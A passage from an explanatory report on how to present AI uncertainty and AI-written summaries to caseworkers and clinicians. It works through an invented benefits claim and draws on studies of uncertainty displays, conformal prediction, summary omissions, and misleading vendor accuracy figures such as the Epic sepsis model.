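| Dots | 20 dots, each an equally likely amount of overpayment, with 10 of them at £0 |
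| Words | This claim may be overpaid |
| Level | Confidence: medium |
| Set of answers | Correct, or undeclared earnings |

Professionals can badly misread uncertainty intervals shown as shaded bands. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their deputies. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many nurses would be absent. In some versions, a lighter band around the forecast line showed the range of likely values, and a note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. But when the researchers asked which days were the most or least uncertain, many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the band. Participants' average scores on these questions ranged from 0.28 to 0.50, where 1 is a perfect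 answer.

The interval in Ms A's notice is simpler because it is a pair of numbers, not a band that changes from day to day. But a caseworker could still misread "42 to 58 percent" as the lowest and highest chance that Ms A herself is being overpaid.

Stating uncertainty as a frequency, such as "50 in 100", seems to help. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people who were given the model's uncertainty as a frequency adjusted their reliance on the model more appropriately. This also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already thinks. A frequency makes clear which group it counts, as "75 of them" did in the first notice on Ms A's claim.

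A dot display turns a forecast into a small number of outcomes that people can count. In a quantile dot plot, software divides the forecast into slices of equal probability and puts one dot in each. With 20 dots, each represents a 5 percent chance. Ms A's plot might have ten dots at £0, six between £1 and £200, and four above £200. The caseworker could count those four dots and see a 20 percent chance that the overpayment is more than £200, which none of the other formats in the table would show.

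Fernandes and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known trials, reported in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. They paid participants according to how well they chose when to leave for a bus stop. With a plot of 50 dots, participants' expected earnings were 97 percent of the best possible, five percentage points more than with no information on uncertainty, and their decisions were more consistent. Plots of the cumulative probability did nearly as well, and both kinds of plot led to better decisions than written statements of the uncertainty. It is harder to say how much dots would help in a benefits office, because a caseworker may never learn what happened to a claim, whereas someone who misjudges a bus finds out within minutes. Also, for a yes-or-no forecast, the dots can show little more than a proportion, such as 10 in 20.

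Words take the least effort to read, but one caseworker can easily read "may be overpaid" as a 20 percent chance and another as 60 percent. Phrasing also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong AI answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a study in which 210 people worked on a puzzle task with an AI system. Hedging influenced their decisions, but it helped only when it appeared on the answers that warranted it. The researchers also found that using the model's own stated uncertainty to decide where to hedge could do more harm than good.

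Levels such as high, medium and low are a compromise between words and numbers. Holstein and colleagues tested them with 80 American participants who estimated apartment prices and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI system's price range. Some participants also saw separate ratings, from very low to very high, of the uncertainty due to chance and the uncertainty due to the system's limited knowledge. These participants moved on average 45 percent of the way towards the AI estimate, compared with 48 percent for those who saw only the range, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, they rejected advice more often when either rating was high. This result was statistically significant for chance and fell just short of significance for limited knowledge.

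That is modest support for separating the kinds of uncertainty. The participants treated both kinds much alike, which is unsurprising because they could only adjust a price and couldn't, for example, ask the owner about the kitchen. The experiment also shows a weakness of levels. The researchers divided each kind of uncertainty into quarters, so "very high" meant the top quarter, however large or small the uncertainty was. A benefits office that did the same would mark a quarter of its claims "very uncertain" even in a year when its tool was excellent.

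More detail about uncertainty does not reliably help. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with AI-written answers, half of them wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step led people to check less for themselves through internet searches and the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers point out that the questions were hard, but the drop in checking is still a warning for an office that wants staff to open the records, because a detailed display of uncertainty can make it seem that somebody has already checked the answer.

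### Sets of possible answers and conformal prediction

A tool can also list every answer that remains plausible. A doctor might see "pneumonia or heart failure", and a long list would suggest that the tool can't narrow the diagnosis much. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding which answers to include so that the list contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 80 percent of the time. It works with any model that gives each possible answer a score.

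Suppose the invented office's supplier has a model that gives probabilities to three answers: the claim is correct, the claimant has undeclared earnings, or the office has made a mistake. The supplier sets up the method using nine past claims that played no part in training the model:

1. Investigate the nine claims to establish the true answer for each.
2. Take the probability that the model gave to the true answer and subtract it from 1. The result is the miss for that claim. It is 0.05 if the model gave the truth 95 percent, and 0.85 if it gave the truth only 15 percent.
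3. Put the nine misses in order: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85.
4. Add one to the number of claims and multiply by the target rate, rounding up if necessary. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth miss, 0.60.
5. For a new claim, calculate the miss for each possible answer and keep the answers at or below 0.60. These are the answers to which the model gives at least 40 percent.

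If the model gives 48 percent to "correct" for Ms A's claim, 42 percent to "undeclared earnings" and 10 percent to "office mistake", the set contains the first two answers because both reach 40 percent. If it gave 90 percent to "correct", the set would contain only that answer. If it gave each answer about a third, the set would be empty. Because an empty set looks like a fault, the office would need to tell staff to treat it as no recommendation.

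The method works because of the order in step 3. If a new claim comes from the same mix as the nine, its miss is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places once it joins the list. The miss therefore has an 80 percent chance of falling in one of the first eight places, and whenever it does, the set includes the true answer. A poor model will still reach 80 percent, but its sets will be too long to be of much use.

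The size of the sample limits what the office can promise. A 95 percent target would require the tenth miss in a list of only nine, so every set would have to include all three answers. The method needs at least 19 past claims before it can rule out any answer at that rate. If the supplier wanted a separate cut-off for red claims from self-employed people, last year's 12 such claims would not be enough.

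The 80 percent guarantee applies to the average across cases, not to each case. Suppose the tool produces sets for 1,000 new claims, 920 from employees and 80 from self-employed people. The sets could include the true answer for 760 of the employees and only 40 of the self-employed. That is 800 out of 1,000, which meets the guarantee, but the rate for self-employed people like Ms A is only 50 percent. The 80 percent is also an average over the samples the supplier might have drawn. With a sample of only nine claims, the rate in a particular office could easily be 65 or 90 percent. If the rules change or a new kind of claimant appears, new claims no longer come from the same mix as the sample, and the guarantee no longer holds.

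There is some evidence that such sets help people. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised controlled trial with a plan registered in advance. People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given sets of a fixed size with the same guarantee. This suggests that sets help more when they are larger for hard cases and smaller for easy ones. The trial does not show that a set is better than "75 of 150" or a single recommendation, because the comparison group also received sets.

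Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, because it is unclear how the guarantee relates to what a decision maker wants. In Ms A's case, if the method wrongly drops "correct" from a set, she may lose her income, while wrongly dropping "office mistake" may only delay a correction. The guarantee treats these errors as equal misses. A set also leaves out how likely each answer is, so "correct, or undeclared earnings" looks the same whether the probabilities are 48 and 42 percent or 55 and 41 percent. For Ms A's caseworker, the set is mainly useful as a prompt to find the document that would tell the two answers apart.

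### The objection from busy staff

Many managers would say that a caseworker's screen shouldn't show how uncertain a recommendation is. Staff with a few minutes for each case need an answer, and if the tool keeps displaying warnings about uncertainty, they may struggle to decide, ignore the tool or stop trusting it.

The German hospital study supports part of this. Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 out of 7 without the uncertainty bands and 3.94 with them. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another thought the information was of little use to an experienced planner. When the tool also showed how the previous month's forecasts had turned out, confidence averaged 4.44, which was not significantly different from either other figure.

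But the same people could still do the main task, which was to identify the days that needed a rota change. They did this almost perfectly with or without the bands, scoring 0.94 and 0.96 out of 1. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they performed, so losing some of it did no measurable harm. In Ms A's office, caseworkers ought to be less confident about suspending payment when the flag they are relying on is wrong half the time.

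Explaining an AI's uncertainty doesn't always lower people's confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty rated their confidence at 5.78 out of 7, the same as those who received no explanation. Both groups reported relying on the AI to a similar extent. Participants were about 0.2 points more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

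*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the stated uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A range is therefore probably safer than a vague warning. However, the participants were members of the public reading about subjects such as immigration and global warming, and they had no decision to make. A small loss of trust may also be appropriate when a tool deserves less of it.

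The more serious difficulty is that knowing a recommendation is uncertain doesn't tell staff what to do about it. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn, 2025) compared people who received AI recommendations alone, people who also saw how uncertain the model was, and people who saw the uncertainty along with guidance on what humans and the AI are each good at. Showing the uncertainty alone did not improve people's decisions or their understanding of the AI. With the guidance, participants were significantly better at relying on their own judgement when they were right to do so, and the combined performance of person and AI also improved to some extent. Skill with numbers did not seem to explain the improvement.

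In the invented office, such guidance could be two sentences long: "The tool can compare a claimant's bank payments with those of thousands of others, which no caseworker could do. It can't find out what a payment was for, but a caseworker can."

One of the hospital's planners said they would plan a staffing buffer when uncertainty about absences was high. The uncertainty is useful to that planner because there is a recognised response to it. An emergency nurse has no time to interpret an uncertainty interval, so the protocol has to specify the response in advance, for instance by telling staff to examine the patient before giving fluids when the sepsis flag is uncertain.

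### When a tool should not recommend anything

A tool can abstain when its uncertainty passes a set limit, giving no recommendation and leaving the case to a person. Allegheny County's tool did a form of this when it withheld a score for lack of data. A tool could also abstain when its prediction set contains too many answers, when there are too few similar past cases, or when the inputs are too far from those in its training data. Many tools have no such limit. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no abstention mechanism in four widely cited medical models.

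LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians, mostly from one university hospital system, about AI that would prescribe drugs without a clinician reviewing each decision. About two-thirds would not permit it without a mechanism that stopped the system and called a clinician when its confidence was low. The clinicians also cared whether the confidence figure was reliable. On a scale from much worse to much better than no mechanism, they rated a mechanism with a calibrated confidence figure 3.71 out of 5 and one with an uncalibrated figure 2.06. Their concern is justified, because the mechanism would not stop a model that is wrong but reports high confidence.

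The clinicians' preferences depended on why the system was uncertain. When several treatments were reasonable and the research did not favour one, 71.0 percent wanted to see the competing options and 15.3 percent wanted the system to abstain and show only the clinical data. When the system had not learned from enough similar patients, 46.9 percent preferred abstention and 36.9 percent still wanted the options. LaRocco and colleagues recommend hiding the recommendation in the second situation, because a poorly supported suggestion can still sway the reader. That is sensible, although fewer than half of the clinicians agreed, and the survey measured their stated preferences rather than how they would decide.

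If the invented office had its tool abstain on all 12 red claims from self-employed people, 72 of the other 138 would be overpayments, so red would be right 52 percent of the time instead of 50. That gain is too small for anyone to notice. The nine self-employed people whose claims were correct would benefit, because no red label would push a caseworker towards suspending their claims. In exchange, caseworkers would do about one extra full review a month, and three overpayments would reach them without a flag.

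Abstention can also be unfair to people with unusual cases, since it mainly affects them. If the office handles abstained claims last, self-employed people will wait longest for their money. The office needs a deadline for these claims and someone with time to review them. Abstention may also shift blame onto staff. LaRocco and colleagues asked who would be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction after a clinician had reviewed and approved the AI's prescription. Respondents assigned the clinician slightly more responsibility when the system had reported low rather than high confidence. Staff who receive the hardest cases with a warning attached might fairly ask for more time, given the extra responsibility.

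People seem to be poor at deciding when to ignore a tool, although leaving that decision to staff would avoid some of these problems. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, reports that AI systems delegate well to people, but that people lack the knowledge of their own abilities they would need to delegate well to AI. However, a tool can measure how unusual a case is only from its own inputs. If Ms A's tool has no input for how often a sales website pays her, it will rate her claim as ordinary. Her caseworker may notice that the claim is unusual, so the caseworker needs a way to set the recommendation aside herself.

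### From the uncertainty to the next step

An office could write its responses down once, for each kind of uncertainty, and put the relevant line on the screen:

| What is uncertain | How staff can recognise it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, because similar claims turn out differently | A middling hit rate from many past cases | Ask for the fact that would tell them apart, such as an invoice or the source of a payment |
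| The hit rate for this kind of claimant | Few similar past cases, such as 12 | Show the counts, decide on documents, and ask the data team to investigate more such claims |
| Whether the tool suits this case | A warning of unusual inputs, or something in the file that the tool has no input for | Set the score aside, decide without it, and consult a colleague who knows this kind of case |
| Whether the recorded outcome matches the reason for acting | An outcome such as "overpaid" that covers very different events | Ask what the past cases involved, and don't treat the label as grounds for a severe action |

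Staff should first check whether the tool suits the case, because if it doesn't, the hit rates don't matter. They should then check what the outcome means before comparing 50 percent with 25.

Nobody in these experiments tested a table like this one. The nearest evidence is the improvement that Schäfer and colleagues found when they added guidance to the display, and their guidance was about abilities in general, not about whom to phone. For Ms A, before her accounts arrived, the result would have been a short notice:

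> Last year we were overpaying 75 of 150 red claims, including any we overpaid through our own mistakes. Only 12 of the 150 came from self-employed people, which is too few to rely on, and we were overpaying 3 of those 12. Ask Ms A for her September accounts and what the £600 was for before deciding whether to suspend payment.

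## Checking summaries and advice written by AI

Ms A's accounts turned her claim amber, so the invented office asks her about the £600, and she replies with a letter. The following week a different caseworker takes over the claim and finds a four-sentence summary from a language model, a kind of AI system that writes text. The summary has no score, colour or threshold, so the notices about hit rates don't help him. It can still influence his decision, because it determines which facts he sees first, and he can't tell from its fluent prose what has been left out.

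AI-written summaries and notes are already common in health and social care. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, says clinicians use its AI-written patient summaries more than 16 million times a month, according to a news digest from the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026). The charity CARE (2026) reports that 85 local authorities in Britain use AI tools to transcribe and write up social care conversations.

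### Invented statements, distortions and omissions

An invented statement has no basis in the source. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. Two of the three recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

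A distortion is a detail from the source that the summary gets wrong, such as a date, an amount or a reason. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, includes an AI summary in which a patient's dose of diabetes medication had gone up because the condition was getting worse. In the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The clinician who spotted this called it a hallucination. Researchers often use that word for distortions as well as inventions, so their counts of hallucinations are not always comparable.

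An omission is missing information that the source contains and the decision needs. Information the decision doesn't need isn't counted, because every summary leaves out most of the file. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* uses a similar test for hospital discharge instructions, counting missing information as an omission only if safe and effective care required it. By the same test, a summary in a benefits office could leave out Ms A's old postcode but not her letter about the £600.

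Omissions are harder to catch than invented or distorted sentences because there is no sentence for the reader to doubt and look up. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR* that a checker has to go through the record, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. This repeats most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

When a document is missing from a summary, the model may have received it and left it out, or may never have received it. Epic's summary tool takes in at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes, according to a trial record that Syfrah reproduces. Even an important letter can't appear in the summary if it falls beyond that limit. As with a gap in a tool's structured data, staff can't see that this has happened unless the screen lists what the model received.

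A second AI model is not much help in catching omissions if it is simply asked to find mistakes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) paired clinical notes with copies that contained one known error and tested whether AI checkers gave the flawed copy a lower score. On their measure, 0.50 is no better than chance. Eight versions of the checker reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of the two methods that did this caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete ones.

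People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Both rates may have been low, but the result suggests that people can catch omissions when they look for them.

### Error rates in clinical summaries and notes

Most of the measurements come from healthcare. Kahl et al. collected physicians' comments on summaries inside a patient record system. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool in live use at Stanford. Lin and colleagues built software that looks for omissions and asked clinicians to judge what it found. Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through their three scribes.

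| Study | Texts | Who judged them | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl et al. | 147 record summaries | 10 physicians, in free-text comments | 46 omissions, 5 hallucinations |
| Shah and colleagues | 719 record summaries | An AI model | 0.73 unsupported and 1.60 contradicted statements per summary |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 summaries of hospital stays | Two clinicians, who reviewed suspected omissions | 5.6 omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician |
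| Fox and colleagues | 565 consultation notes | Two AI models, with a third to settle splits; clinicians checked samples | At least one error in 31.3% of notes |

The physicians in the first study reported about one omission for every three summaries, while Lin's clinicians confirmed several in each. The tools were different, but part of the gap is probably due to how people looked for omissions. People commenting on a summary report what they happen to notice, whereas Lin's clinicians had the full notes and a list of suspected omissions.

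The standard of review matters at least as much. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction to the AI reviewers with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that counted as real rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error, depending on the standard. An office therefore can't compare two suppliers' error rates unless the same reviewers applied the same rules to both.

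An error rate can also sound reassuring because it is measured per sentence rather than per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study by researchers linked to a supplier, in which 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of 12,999 sentences. If such errors occurred independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

Many of these errors would do little harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 visits and found hallucinations and omissions, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Doctors who gave feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries (Stanford University, 2026) generally rated them low risk, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. A few errors can still be serious when the average risk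 is low. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, classed 10 of 19 hallucinations and the only omission it found as major, meaning that they affected diagnosis or management.

People also write flawed summaries. In the study of simulated primary care records, reviewers noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' own. A colleague might also have left out Ms A's letter, but the new caseworker could ask that colleague what else was in the file.

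Reviewing a draft removes errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But polished text may receive less scrutiny. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of those written by physicians, and senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

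### Social work and asylum cases

Evidence from social work shows that errors get into official records, but not how often. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published an interview study of AI transcription in social work. CARE reports that some official records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, social workers were enthusiastic about the time they saved, while the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

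A false warning of this kind can stay in the record after the meeting. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) points out that small inaccuracies in a summary can persist and accumulate when later documents draw on it. The next social worker may have no recording or transcript to check the record against.

The official evaluation closest to Ms A's situation concerns asylum claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for caseworkers. Technical specialists read every summary first and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have caught those summaries themselves. The Home Office found decisions of similar quality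 with and without the tool, but the caseworkers using it saw only summaries that had passed the specialists' check.

Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, warns that the Home Office's tools may "filter out" crucial information and that applicants don't see the output. Applicants are well placed to notice an omission; Ms A, for example, would see at once that her letter was missing.

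### Source-linked statements

A source-linked summary attaches a citation to each statement so the reader can open the record behind it. Duke University's health system built a tool called Scout that does this. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinical staff complete 10 cases each, half with Scout and half with the ordinary records. They told participants to verify their work when using Scout, but cases still took less time with it, averaging 6.03 minutes compared with 9.67 with the ordinary records.

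Senior physicians then scored the completed work without knowing which cases had involved Scout. Accuracy was no worse with Scout, and completeness was 0.84 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale. Staff who used the tool and checked its output therefore seem to have left out less than staff who searched the records without it. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and covered one health system.

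An AI summary can cite a real record that doesn't support its claim. Suppose a summary says "Ms A had £600 of undeclared earnings in September" and links to her bank statement. The statement is hers and the amount is correct, but the statement doesn't show that the money was earnings. Readers who check only the amount will accept the claim. They need to check whether the record supports every part of the claim, and whether a later record contradicts it.

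Gao and colleagues found examples of both problems when they checked 187 statements about five patients by hand. An AI checker had marked 17 as unsupported, but 11 of these were supported, which suggests that Stanford's automated count may also be too high. Of the other six, two were correct but lacked a proper citation, and some relied on outdated information that newer records contradicted. Outdated statements are easy to miss because the summary may match the cited note exactly.

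It is less clear how often readers open the links. The Duke trial measured time, workload and quality, but not how often readers clicked. Some Home Office caseworkers said they saved little time because their summaries had no references, so at least some readers want references. But a detailed display can discourage people from using links, as it did in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. An office can record how often its staff open the links, though a click doesn't prove that anyone read the page.

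### A model's stated confidence and reasoning

When a language model writes "I am 90 percent confident", it generates the figure in the same way as the rest of its text, not by counting past results, as with 75 of 150 red claims. The figure is useful only if somebody has checked that such figures are calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the answers given with 90 percent confidence are correct. Even then, it could not account for a letter that the model never received.

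Asking the model whether its summary is complete has a similar weakness. When Fox and colleagues gave their AI checkers single notes, with no intact copy to compare them with, none of the eight versions flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones. A model's assurance that nothing important is missing is therefore very weak evidence that the summary includes everything important in the file.

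Many models can also write out their reasoning step by step, but this text can contain the same errors as a summary. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) found invented claims and omissions in the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-4o, which generally made the fewest errors. An AI model counted the errors, and a clinical expert who reviewed a sample agreed with at least 97 percent of those it flagged. GPT-4o is now an old model and newer ones may do better, but a reader still can't tell from the reasoning alone whether it is sound. The reasoning also may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. A caseworker can use it as a list of things to look up. If it includes "The £600 is unexplained", for instance, he can search for an explanation.

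### Four accurate sentences about Ms A

The invented summary on the new caseworker's screen reads:

> Ms A is self-employed and told the office in April that she earned an average of £900 a month. Her bank account received £1,600 in September, including £600 from someone with the same surname. Her accounts show earnings of £1,375 for that month.

Below it, the model suggests a next step: "Suspend payment until Ms A explains the £600."

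Every sentence in the summary is accurate, and every citation leads to a record that supports it. Together, the sentences suggest that Ms A has under-reported her income. But the summary leaves out her letter, which explains that her sister lent her the £600 to repair her van, and the signed agreement she enclosed to repay £50 a month. It also leaves out the office's rule that benefits depend on a whole year's earnings. The suggested step would seem reasonable to someone who had read only the summary, but the full file shows that it isn't.

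These checks would find the letter:

| Check | Result for Ms A | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the summary, write down what the decision depends on, then look for each item | The summary lacks her explanation of the £600 | 1 minute |
| Compare the list of documents the model read with the contents of the file | The model read 13 of 14 documents and missed a scanned letter | 1 minute |
| Open everything the claimant has sent since the office's last question | The letter and the loan agreement | 3 minutes |
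| Open the citation for each sentence | All four sentences are accurate | 2 minutes |

The first check uses the method that helped the AI checkers, listing the facts and then looking for each one. The caseworker should write his list before he reads the summary, because afterwards he is likely to list what the summary mentions. The second check works only if the tool shows which documents the model read. Even then, it would miss a letter that the model read but left out of the summary. The citation check finds nothing here, although it is the one that would catch an invented statement or a distortion.

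The letter doesn't settle the claim, because Ms A wrote it herself. A bank statement showing the first £50 repayment would be better evidence, and the caseworker now knows to ask for it.

Suppose that reading the whole file takes 20 minutes and reading the summary takes one. The checks take seven, so using the summary saves 12 minutes per claim, compared with 19 without the checks. Over the office's 650 red and amber claims, that is 130 hours a year instead of about 206.

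Actual time savings vary just as much. The Home Office's tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, or 32 percent, based on self-reported times. That figure excludes the time specialists spent screening the summaries. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Drafts that nobody uses also take time to read. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used only 19.4 percent of their AI-drafted replies.

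If a wrongful suspension takes three hours of staff time to put right, seven minutes of checking per claim saves as much time as it takes when it prevents one wrongful suspension in about every 26 claims. If it prevents only one in 100, the office uses a little under nine hours of staff time for each one prevented, after deducting the three hours saved. That still seems worthwhile to avoid stopping the income of someone who is entitled to it.

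The time saved also depends on the length of the file. If Ms A's file took only eight minutes to read, the summary and its checks would save no time, and the caseworker would do better to read the file.

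## Turning supplier documents into evidence for staff

A caseworker can check a summary of Ms A's file against the file itself, but can't use the file to check the supplier's claim to the invented office that "the tool is 94.7 percent accurate." Although the figure is true, it doesn't help anyone decide whether to suspend Ms A's payment.

### What the documents are for

Vendor documentation is what a supplier says about its system in writing. A model card summarises one model's intended use, training data and test results. A fact sheet covers a whole product and is often also marketing material. Tender answers are the replies a supplier gives to a buyer's questions when competing for a contract. Some governments also keep public registers of the algorithms their agencies use, and EU law requires some systems to come with instructions for use. Most of these documents help an organisation decide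 whether to buy or approve a tool, and a register lets the public know that an agency is using it.

Suppliers mostly publish averages because buyers compare them. These averages describe the people in the supplier's test, who may have little in common with an office's own claimants. The supplier may also have tested the tool on tidy historical records, while staff work with incomplete ones. Lawton and colleagues observe that AI systems for recommending treatment have done well on paper and in the lab but have so far disappointed in practice. If a product scores claims, reads scanned letters and writes summaries, a single figure for the whole product doesn't show how well it does each task. Suppliers also choose which measures to publish, so even accurate figures can make a product look better than it is.

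### How 94.7 percent can be true

The invented supplier took its figure from the office's review of last year's 10,000 claims and counted both red and amber as flags. The tool flagged 160 of the 200 claims the office was overpaying and left 9,310 of the 9,800 correct ones green, so it was right about 9,470 claims, or 94.7 percent.

A tool that flagged nobody would have been right about all 9,800 correct claims, making it 98 percent accurate but worthless. When an outcome is rare, a tool's accuracy depends almost entirely on ordinary claims that nobody doubted. Ms A's caseworker is looking at a flagged claim, so the more useful figure is the share of flags that are right, which is only about one in four.

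Accuracy can also make a useful tool look bad. A manager who cancelled the contract because 94.7% is lower than 98% would be making a mistake. The office would expect to find 13 overpayments in 650 claims picked at random, whereas the tool's 650 flags included 160, about 12 times as many.

The supplier could have published any of these figures from the same review:

| Claim | Count behind it |
|---|---|
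| 94.7% accurate | 9,470 of 10,000 claims |
| Leaves 95% of correct claims alone | 9,310 of 9,800 correct claims |
| Finds 80% of overpayments | 160 of 200 overpaid claims |
| Green is right 99.6% of the time | 9,310 of 9,350 green claims |
| Flags are right 25% of the time | 160 of 650 flagged claims |

All five are true, but a supplier has little reason to lead with the last one. If the supplier counted only red as a flag, it could claim 98 percent accuracy, the same as a tool that flagged nobody.

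### The area under the curve

Another common headline figure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of overpaid claims that the tool would flag against the share of correct claims it would flag, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen overpaid claim a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a tool that ranks every overpaid claim above every correct one has an AUC of 1.

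The invented office can work out an AUC from the colours alone. Its 200 overpaid and 9,800 correct claims make 1,960,000 possible pairs:

| Overpaid claims | Correct claims with a lower colour | Correct claims with the same colour | Pairs ranked correctly, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 red | 9,725 | 75 | 75 × 9,762.5 = 732,187.5 |
| 85 amber | 9,310 | 415 | 85 × 9,517.5 = 808,987.5 |
| 40 green | 0 | 9,310 | 40 × 4,655 = 186,200 |

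The total is 1,727,375 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so caseworkers can't use it to work out what share of flags are right at the threshold their office uses. They could easily misread it as meaning that 88 percent of flags are right.

The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either. Suppose the neighbouring office overpays 1 percent of its claims, and the tool flags the same shares of overpaid and correct claims there. Its AUC is still 0.88, but only 80 of its 575 flags (14 percent) are right. Its accuracy is 94.85 percent, slightly higher than in Ms A's office, even though more of its flags are wrong.

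An AUC is useful for comparing two tools on the same claims, but it rises a great deal when a tool gets easy comparisons right, such as ranking an overpaid claim above that of an employee with steady wages. Ms A's caseworker needs a tool that can tell an overpaid self-employed claimant from one whose claim is correct, and a tool with an AUC of 0.88 could still be poor at that.

### The Epic sepsis model

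The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, is a well-known case of a supplier's figures not holding up in a hospital. Epic, the American patient records company, built and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays in the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of those stays.

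Epic's internal documentation and other data it had reported with health systems gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan researchers found 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* also gives the results at the hospital's threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis that the model flagged | 33% |
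| Stays without sepsis that it left unflagged | 83% |
| Flags that were right | 12% |
| Unflagged stays that were free of sepsis | 95% |

About 93 percent of all stays were free of sepsis, compared with 95 percent of stays without an alert, so the absence of an alert added very little information. These figures also imply that the model classified roughly 80 percent of stays correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93 percent correctly. A nurse at the hospital would have needed to know that about seven in eight alerts were wrong and that two-thirds of sepsis cases got no alert.

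Epic and the Michigan researchers defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis", but considered the billing codes Epic relied on imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Timing matters because the purpose of finding sepsis early is to start treatment promptly, as Habib (2021) explains in the journal's editorial on the study. A billing code can confirm that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, so an alert that came too late to help, after a doctor had already diagnosed sepsis, could still count as a success.

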